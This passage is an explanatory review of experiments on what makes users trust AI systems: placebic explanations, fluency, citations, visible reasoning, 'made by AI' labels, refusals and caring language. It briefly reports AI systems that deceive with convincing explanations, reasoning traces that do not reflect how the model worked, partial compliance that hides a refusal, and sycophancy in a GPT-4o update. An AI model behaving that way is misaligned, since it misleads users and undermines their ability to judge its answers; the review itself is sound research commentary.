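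Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence by giving people an explanation with no content, called a *placebic* explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a copying machine.

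In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in computing, to use it to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third read how the app calculated calories and nutritional values, and how certain a recommendation was.

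| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading nothing about how it worked. However, one of the empty explanations included the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and some participants mentioned it when they explained their choice of lunch. So the salad may have appealed to people because the app presented it as the best choice. With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results, and they suggested repeating the study with decisions that matter more, such as medical ones.

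Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, repeated the comparison with 37 school students aged 13 to 18 and measured each belief separately. The students solved five mathematics exercises on a website called Wiski, which suggested what to do next after each one. Twelve students saw a real explanation: a statement that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read that the exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw only that it was recommended.

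The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen student with a real explanation gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen student from another group. If explanations made no difference, that chance would be about 50%. The p-values are in brackets.

| Rating | Real against none | Real against empty |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 72% (.029) | 74% (.023) |
| Benevolence | 72% (.030) | 67% (.074) |
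| Integrity | 58% (.261) | 69% (.054) |
| Trust in the recommendations (one question) | 63% (.137) | 33% (.937) |

Compared with no explanation, real explanations raised beliefs in competence and benevolence, the same two beliefs that "how" explanations raised in Wang and Benbasat's study. The evidence is fairly weak. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only increases, and ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both results just above .05. The one-question measure didn't show the same pattern, and if anything, the students with empty explanations scored higher on it.

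Empty explanations did not significantly change any of the beliefs compared with no explanation. Several students noticed that the explanations were empty, and one asked for a fuller explanation of why the suggested exercise was better to solve. Another was satisfied: "the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Two students who had seen no explanation seemed to think they had received one. Even so, students with empty explanations accepted more of the recommended exercises than students with none. They may have needed only slight encouragement, because picking the wrong exercise had very minor consequences for them.

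An explanation with bad content can hurt a system's reputation more than an empty one. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People were clearly paying attention to the content and using it to judge the system's ability.

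These findings are compatible if people react to content mainly when they can see something wrong with it. People can easily see that a system has highlighted the wrong part of a photograph, but "the algorithm calculated it" contains nothing to disagree with. A fluent explanation of a false claim is harder to recognize as wrong, and the title of a 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, suggests that people often fail to do so.

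### Confidence without accuracy, and the reverse

Explanations can improve both users' decisions and their impressions of a system, but they don't always do both. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations helped people judge whether stock price predictions were correct, and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept mistakes.

In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 participants had to infer the missing panel in a visual pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then again after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph by a language model or a map of the parts of the image that had mattered most. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed people's confidence. The explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out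 of 5, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Two larger experiments in the same work compared separate groups of 20 people. Each person answered ten questions with help from an AI that got six of them right. One experiment used similar visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

| Task and display | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
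|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, none of the differences between displays was statistically significant. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. The people who saw explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, although they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

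Explanations helped with the logic questions but not the visual puzzles, perhaps because readers can check a verbal argument against a question's wording but must solve much of a puzzle again to check a verbal account of its pattern. But the explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the logic explanations may have been better. People's ratings of trust did not differ significantly between displays on either task, so measuring trust alone would have missed the 24-point gain in accuracy.

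Many systems display charts of how much each input contributed to a prediction, and people without technical training often misread them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model describe such charts in ordinary words, and showed 128 people charts with and without the descriptions in seven situations. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Further analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better.

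Truss and colleagues measured what people thought of the system, how helpful they found the descriptions and how long they spent on each page. The results therefore don't show whether people understood the system better or whether the extra trust was deserved. There is reason for caution, because some people felt they understood Eiband's nutrition app after reading empty explanations.

Explanations seem more useful when they point to something people can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players competed alongside AI teammates. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

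In one question, teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans correctly guessed nitrogen. One AI teammate reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. A team that went by the confidence scores would have switched to the wrong answer, but anyone who knows that boron and fluorine are elements 5 and 9 can see that the answer must be element 7. In general, the scores were nearly useless for deciding who was right when humans and AI disagreed.

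The AI teammates in Gor and colleagues' study wrote their own explanations rather than being randomly assigned them, so the teammates that cited clues may also have been better at answering questions. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs that an AI's answer was right, but players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. A quoted clue can therefore help people check an answer, but it can also persuade people who don't check it.

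Experts are better able to do that checking. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in recordings of patients' sleep. When the specialists then used an AI to review their marks, their median performance was about 30% better with a transparent version than with one that gave only its results. The transparent version took longer to use. It also displayed confidence scores and the AI's decision threshold, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

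### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers can also explain where a model is likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how familiar that kind of image was to the model, along with a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

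For each photograph, participants rated their trust in the assessment and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for good estimates. Of the differences in what people learned beforehand, only the warning about limits reliably affected how closely these ratings matched the AI's real performance. The warning did not reliably affect how well calibrated their trust in the system as a whole was. People were no better calibrated by the end of the 15 photographs.

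The set of photographs people saw mattered much more than anything they had learned beforehand. The warning, like an overall accuracy figure, applied equally to every photograph, so it could help people decide which assessment to doubt only if they could retake the photograph and see whether the assessment changed.

### Do explanations make an unreliable system seem well-meaning?

Liao and Sundar conjecture that explanations raise trust in an unreliable model by improving people's opinion of its process or its makers' intentions, rather than of its ability. They offer this alternative to the explainability heuristic as a possible reading of earlier experiments and have no data of their own.

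*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a test. In it, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. They read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score. The score was accurate for three applicants, judging by the ratings of psychology graduate students, and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's grades, experience and skills had raised or lowered the score.

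People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5), but when its scores were too low, their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. The effect on ratings was small, with a correlation of −.17 between seeing the charts and departing from the inaccurate scores. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to expose the mistakes. One chart, for example, showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average.

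The charts had almost no effect on how competent people thought the algorithm was, even though people followed its mistakes more closely. This matches the conjecture's prediction about ability. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a chart's presence as a sign of transparency, which some researchers count as part of integrity. They measured only competence, so they could not test this explanation.

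This support is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, people who saw the charts didn't report more trust in the algorithm either. If the charts had persuaded people by making the algorithm seem honest or well-intentioned, their answers to "How much do you trust the algorithm?" should have shown somewhat more trust. Second, the questions about competence included the statement "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions," which is almost exactly what Liao and Sundar mean by a sound process. The experiment therefore partly measured one of the beliefs that should have risen. Averaging could have hidden a rise on that single statement, but there is no sign of one.

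The charts may simply have made each score more convincing without changing anyone's opinion of the algorithm. Someone who reads that an applicant lost points for poor English may look for weaknesses in the applicant's English and find some. Similarly, the school students accepted more recommendations after an empty explanation without thinking better of the website.

Other studies support one half of the conjecture better than the other. Wang and Benbasat, and more tentatively Ooge and colleagues, provide reasonable evidence that explanations can make a system seem better intentioned. But in both studies, explanations of how the system worked also raised perceived competence. Nourani and colleagues found that the quality of explanations changed people's estimates of accuracy, which are judgments of ability. Mao and colleagues displayed a short rationale on Reddit that did not reliably raise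 perceived intelligence, but they didn't vary how reliable the assistant was.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) included a deliberately less accurate system. Participants accepted it more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, which the study links to perceived fairness. The conjecture would predict a result like this, but the greater acceptance could also have come from a higher opinion of the system's ability.

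To confirm the conjecture, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a reliable or an unreliable system, and to no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They would then ask separately about the system's ability, the soundness of its process, its honesty and its makers' goodwill, and record how often people followed its mistakes. Three accounts predict different changes when an unreliable system explains itself:

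| Account | Perceived ability | Perceived good intent or sound process | Trust in the system | Following its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability heuristic | Rises | Need not change | Rises | Rises |
| Liao and Sundar's conjecture | Doesn't rise | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Explanations only make each answer more convincing | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Rises |

The conjecture predicts that perceived ability won't change, and a statistically insignificant result isn't enough to establish that. Researchers would have to show that any effect on perceived ability is too small to matter and smaller than the effect on perceived intent or process. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group, and Ooge and colleagues had only 12 or 13.

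The questions would also have to measure separate beliefs. Ventura and colleagues found that people had great difficulty distinguishing their trust in an assessment from its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Researchers could test the questions beforehand by showing some people a better track record, which should raise perceived ability much more than perceived goodwill.

Even if the ratings followed the expected pattern, they wouldn't show whether a belief in good intent caused the extra trust or just accompanied it. A study could test this by telling half the participants, truthfully, that the law required the company to provide explanations. A required explanation is poor evidence of the company's goodwill, but people can learn just as much from it about how the system works. If explanations raised trust much less among the participants told about the law, a belief in good intent would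 be a likely reason for the original effect. If they raised trust just as much, people were probably responding to what the explanations suggested about the system's process or ability.

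## Generated text and images

Developers can usually add an explanation to a diagnosis or remove it without changing the diagnosis. A chatbot's reply is harder to divide up, because users judge the answer and form an impression of who is answering from the same words. Suppose a symptom checker writes, "A one-sided headache with sensitivity to light usually means migraine. That must be miserable, but most people find a treatment that helps." The first sentence gives a diagnosis and sounds like it comes from someone who has seen many such patients. The second sounds sympathetic while also giving a fact about treatment.

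Free text is also harder to check than a label, because one paragraph can contain both true and false claims. It is harder to study too. Researchers can change the percentage shown with a label without changing the label, but making a paragraph longer or plainer usually changes what it claims.

A feature of a text is evidence of ability only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones are fluent. A fluent answer then has a 71% chance of being right, so the user learns almost nothing from its fluency. If another feature appeared in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an answer with it would have a 90% chance of being right.

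| Feature | What it would have to go with to be evidence of ability | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Knowledge of the subject | Models write smoothly about things they get wrong |
| Length | Fuller coverage without more mistakes | Each extra claim is another chance to be wrong |
| Detail | Specifics that are true and relevant | Invented specifics look like real ones |
| Citations | Sources that exist and support the claim | Readers rarely open them |
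| Visible reasoning | Sound steps that really led to the answer | A model can produce plausible steps for a wrong answer |

### Fluency

Fluent writing about medicine used to be some evidence that the writer had studied it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models' false answers often match their true ones in tone and fluency, so this inference is much weaker for a chatbot.

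Leaving things out can also make a text easier to read. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to try a tool that supposedly translated English into Chinese and back. Participants saw the original next to the final English version. The researchers had prepared every output in advance. For the readable versions, ChatGPT-4 paraphrased the originals. For the faithful versions, a researcher revised those paraphrases to restore missing content. Some participants saw simple stories, and others saw passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*.

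One measure of faithfulness is the overlap between the sets of content words in the original (*S*) and in the output (*T*):

overlap = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|

This is the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number of different words that appear in either.

| | Stories, readable | Stories, faithful | *Meditations*, readable | *Meditations*, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original | 38% | 71% | 14% | 45% |
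| Rated quality (1–7) | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Trust in the tool's performance (0–10) | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |

People who read the stories rated the faithful version higher and trusted the tool more. Those who read the *Meditations* rated the two versions about equally, even though they could see the original. Perhaps they didn't understand the original well enough to notice what the paraphrase had lost. If so, the patients who most need a chatbot to simplify a specialist's letter would also be the least able to check the simplified version.

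Participants may instead have noticed the losses and accepted them in exchange for readable philosophy. Their answers to a single question about overall quality are consistent with either explanation. The researchers also tested the readable and faithful versions in different periods rather than randomly assigning people to them, so attitudes to AI could have changed between the tests. But a general change would probably have affected both the philosophy and the stories, so it doesn't easily explain why only the stories showed a difference.

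The trust questions in this study covered only accuracy and reliability, so they measured perceived ability, not benevolence. Even so, people who trusted the tool's performance more also said they would be more comfortable using it to translate personal information, on topics from their work to their bodies. This is only a correlation, but it is a little worrying, because a good translation is no evidence of who will keep the text or what they will do with it.

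Polished writing may help most when the content comes from someone who knows the subject. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with machine learning expertise rated research abstracts. They rated abstracts that researchers had written and a model had edited highest for clarity and trustworthiness, and abstracts that a model had written from the full paper lowest. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, so the low ratings may not apply to abstracts by current models.

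### Length and detail

A longer answer may be more useful because it covers more of what the user needs. But its length isn't a reason to believe all of it, since each added claim could be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is entirely true 86% of the time (0.95³), and one with ten claims only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Detail is useful to people who can check it. The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments, for example, could compare an explanation with the clues in the question. But a patient who reads that a drug "helps 62% of patients within two hours" can't tell from the sentence whether the figure comes from a trial or the model made it up.

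The experimental evidence on both features is thin. None of the experiments described here varied the length or detail of an answer while keeping its claims the same. Palod and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, but that finding concerns the explanations as a whole. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) comes closest to testing length. It compared brief and extensive displays of a model's reasoning and found that people agreed with the model equally often with either. This contradicts earlier research on persuasion, which generally found longer arguments more convincing.

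### Citations and other additions to AI search results

The largest experiment on citations also tested several other displays. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same nine answers, but the researchers randomly assigned people to different presentations of them:

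- One group saw the AI answers alone.
- Another saw the same text as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not written it.
- A third saw the AI answers with clickable reference links.
- A fourth saw coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant.
- A fifth saw what percentage of users had supposedly found the information helpful.
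- A sixth first read a general account of how AI search works, with its pros and cons.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

| Difference from the AI answers alone | Trust | Willingness to share |
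|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Helpfulness percentage | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| General account of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Reference links raised trust, and highlighting lowered it. Both effects held up when Li and Aral checked them against 500 random reshufflings of the groups, but the slightly higher trust in ordinary search results did not. The effect of links was also small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

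Li and Aral then tested whether the links had to work. For seven of the queries, they prepared a second version of the answer with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. People trusted the two versions about equally (a difference of 0.02 points). This held even when the bad link was in the first answer they saw, which they spent the most time on.

This doesn't show that people would trust an answer with only invented sources, since each altered answer had just one bad link. A broken link also looks fine until someone clicks on it. People whose answers included links made only about one extra click for every three answers, so most of them probably left most of the links unopened and saw only that the answers had links.

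In a real answer to a question about government policy to fight inflation, Google listed measures for fighting *deflation*, such as raising public spending, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly raised trust, so the links made people trust a wrong answer more, even though the article's subject revealed the mistake.

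Links can have the opposite effect when people use them to check claims. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, possibly because it exposed the model's mistakes. They relied on the model about as much with either interface, but several had little time to edit its answers, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

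Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust even when people saw green as well as orange, but nearly all of the loss seems to come from answers with only orange highlighting. Those answers scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours, while the average drop for the whole group was 0.16. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, the drop for answers with both colours was between zero and 0.05 points. Green highlighting still did not raise trust above the level for plain answers, although a developer would probably expect it to reassure people.

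The helpfulness percentages had almost no effect on average because some were high and others low. Answers scored 0.21 points lower when 5–35% of users had supposedly found them helpful than when 65–95% had, as the bandwagon heuristic would predict.

The general account of AI search did not change average trust on any topic. People read that Google's system could reduce inaccuracies but could also misrepresent facts, and these messages may have cancelled each other out. People who had never used generative AI did trust the answers more after reading the account, perhaps because they had fewer opinions of their own to weigh against it.

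The trust score can't separate ability from benevolence. Accuracy and completeness mostly reflect ability, and bias is closer to integrity, but participants weren't asked whose interests the answer served. Participants may have thought that a system with links knew more, or that its makers were being open with them. The experiment took place in March and April 2024, when about a third of participants had never used an AI search engine. People who now see such answers every day may react differently.

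### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and chatbots often display these steps or a summary of them. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the steps did not faithfully reflect what the model had done, even though they look like a record of how it reached its answer. A sound step can also lead to a wrong answer.

Palod and colleagues tested whether such displays help people who can't work out the answer themselves. They gave 125 people with a high-school education very difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people. Each person saw eight problems with a model's answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

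| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

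Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two was therefore as large as with two-sided arguments. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument a little better, since people who read it accepted slightly more wrong answers. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

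People were poor judges of which display showed how the model had worked. They called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They called the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases, even though it was the only display that came from the original process. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be right, but only half of all the answers were.

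Visible reasoning can also lead people to rely less on information that the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, some participants had an important piece of information, "Personality Fit", and learned that the AI did not have it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when no reasoning was displayed, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Agreement rose less among people without the extra information, from 88.7% to about 90%, though it also had less room to rise. The study calls agreement "trust", but it is a measure of reliance.

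People notice some kinds of flaws better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

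| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in similar judgments (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people didn't notice the missing steps, even though they were asked directly whether there was an error. Ordinary users would probably miss more, since nobody asks them to check. Readers of the *Meditations* may have had the same difficulty, because omissions are harder to spot.

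Trust correlated strongly with agreement (.82), which Park and colleagues interpret as people trusting the reasoning because they like the verdict. That may be part of the explanation, but contradictions and invented details lowered both agreement and trust, so people also paid attention to the content. Some of the correlation could come from people who rejected both the verdict and the system because they saw a flaw. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but didn't change their trust.

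None of these experiments measured benevolence. *Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closer because it examined how displaying a chatbot's "thinking" affects its perceived warmth, empathy and competence when people seek its help. People described a chatbot with no visible thinking as less warm, and as making little effort or taking little interest in them. The content of the thinking also affected how capable and well-meaning the chatbot seemed, though the evidence about goodwill comes from people's comments, not a separate rating. The impression of effort is also a poor guide to intent, since a developer can easily display a few lines of "thinking" before any answer.

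### The "made by AI" label

Readers may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. In *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 142 participants read answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4 wrote others of about the same length, which the researchers checked against the professionals' versions. Each answer carried a label crediting either "Human Professionals" or AI, regardless of who had written it. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale.

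| Real author | Labelled as human professionals | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

When the labels were the same, people trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals' text, by 0.06 to 0.11 points. They trusted any given text 0.20 to 0.25 points less when the label credited AI. Because the label had the larger effect, truthful labels would reverse the ranking. Professionals' text labelled as theirs scored 4.01, and GPT-4's text labelled as AI scored 3.87.

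Participants' comments suggest why. They found AI's answers simpler, better structured and easier to understand. They valued professionals for their training and experience, which are reasons to believe in their ability. They also valued professionals' empathy and "moral and professional obligations", which are closer to benevolence and integrity. The trust score averaged 13 ratings into one number, so it doesn't show which of these beliefs the label changed.

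Everyone in this study saw answers with each label but none without a label, so the gap could be a penalty for AI or a bonus for professionals. Two other studies make the bonus more plausible. In Li and Aral's experiment, describing the same text as AI-generated instead of an ordinary search result did not reliably affect trust, although it made people less willing to share the text. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) had 1,641 people rate news, travel descriptions, health articles and jokes, all written by humans, with labels crediting a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. The label made no difference to how trustworthy, original or well presented people found the text. An AI label may therefore be the biggest disadvantage when the alternative is a doctor, and a much smaller one when the alternative is an unknown writer or a website, but the studies differ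 in too many other ways to settle this.

The label in the 2024 experiment did affect opinions of the creator, which a question about the text alone would have missed. When people thought AI had been involved, they considered the creator less qualified, thought less effort had gone into the text, and were less satisfied with it. Being qualified is a matter of ability. Effort could suggest that creators care about the reader, or only that they are thorough, and the study did not ask about goodwill.

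Readers can also guess whether AI was involved when a text has no label. The experts in Akpinar and colleagues' study couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, but they were confident in their guesses, and their ratings of clarity and credibility varied with whether they believed AI was involved. A company that omits the label therefore can't count on people to judge the text by its content alone.

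### Generated images

A realistic picture is good evidence that a system can make realistic pictures, but poor evidence that they are accurate. If a symptom checker illustrates its diagnosis with a convincing image of a rash, the patient still doesn't know whether the rash is typical of the disease or whether the app diagnoses well.

*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tested how convincing generated images of false claims look. Twenty people each rated 100 images without any information about how they had been made. Images from GPT-Image-2 scored consistently high for visual credibility in a range of formats. The study attributes this to image generators' ability to copy the look of trusted sources, such as news pages, official documents and documentary photographs. A letterhead or a news layout used to be some evidence of a claim's source because imitating one well took effort, but it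 is much weaker evidence if anyone can produce one by typing a request.

People also form impressions of the people they see in pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) cites earlier research in which faces made by an older type of image generator often seemed more trustworthy than real ones, and people were less likely to question whether they were genuine. It also cites research in which the label "potentially misleading" reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation more than the label "AI-generated" did. This makes sense because "AI-generated" describes how an image was made, not whether its message is false.

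These studies measured whether an image looks credible, whether a face looks trustworthy and whether people would share a picture. None measured what users concluded about the system that made the image, so they provide no direct evidence about its perceived ability or benevolence. A direct test could have an app give people the same written diagnosis with no picture, an irrelevant but attractive picture, or an accurate and useful one, and then ask them separately how good they think the app is at diagnosis and whether they think it has their interests in mind. If the irrelevant picture raised either rating, people would be responding to its appearance, because it contains no information about their illness.

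## Cues of whose interests the system serves

A symptom checker's responses give a patient better evidence than a picture does of whether the app serves their interests. The app might decline to guess about chest pain, send the patient to a pharmacist, mention that another company's pills are cheaper, or write "I'm sorry you're going through this." A provider that cares about patients could do any of these, but so could one that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits, sell pills or keep patients coming back.

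A cue that a system serves its users' interests is evidence of good intent only if a self-interested provider would be less likely to display it than a well-meaning one. A pill seller can express sympathy at no cost, but loses a sale by telling a patient not to buy any pills. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend cues that are expensive for the provider.

### Refusing, abstaining and referring

A provider can add a line of instructions that makes a chatbot refuse certain questions, and doing so may protect the provider. The evidence suggests that people seldom see a refusal as a sign of care or caution.

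In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's responses to 18 questions on everyday subjects such as health and law. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong. The AI never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, depending on the group. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the AI had too little information or that it had conflicting information.

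People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers came in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more satisfying only when refusals were rare.

People rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused, which suggests they didn't take refusals as a sign of caution. In this experiment they were right not to trust the answers more, because the AI that refused still gave wrong answers to other questions. People who strongly dislike uncertainty judged refusing systems more harshly. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so they may be the people a well-placed refusal would help most.

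The refusals in this experiment were about missing knowledge, so they had more to do with ability than with goodwill. Other studies cover refusals for safety reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites work by Wester and colleagues in which people found curt refusals more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than refusals that offered information or pointed them elsewhere. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five responses ranging from a flat refusal to full compliance. People viewed partial compliance, which gave general information but left out the specific help without saying it was refusing, more favourably than a flat refusal. This gives developers an incentive to conceal that the system has withheld something.

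A system can also abstain from giving advice on some decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them on every decision or only on some. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI skipped some decisions, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

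The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own opinions, so they welcome a break, while less confident people wanted the help and didn't get it. The experiment doesn't show whether either group thought the AI was being considerate. But it shows how easy abstention is to imitate, because the AI's stated policy was to advise selectively, and participants had no way to find out that the researchers had chosen at random which decisions it would skip.

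Referring a user to a person may be a better cue, depending on who the person is. The company behind a symptom checker earns nothing by sending someone to a public emergency department, but it may earn a fee by sending them to one of its own doctors. The two messages could be almost identical, so a patient would have to know who profits from the appointment. A referral can also seem like a rejection. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research on mental health support in which people experienced refusal as part of a relationship and not just as a safety measure. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks might take a helpline number as a sign that it wants to be rid of them. None of the experiments described here compared referrals that benefit the provider with referrals that don't.

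### Caring language and agreement

Caring language is the easiest cue to produce, since a developer can request a warm tone with a one-sentence instruction. It may also be effective, because Mao and colleagues found that human-likeness was more closely associated with perceived benevolence than with perceived ability or integrity.

Agreement is easy to produce, and a company has a commercial reason to produce it if people return to systems that take their side. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It became widely known when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable".

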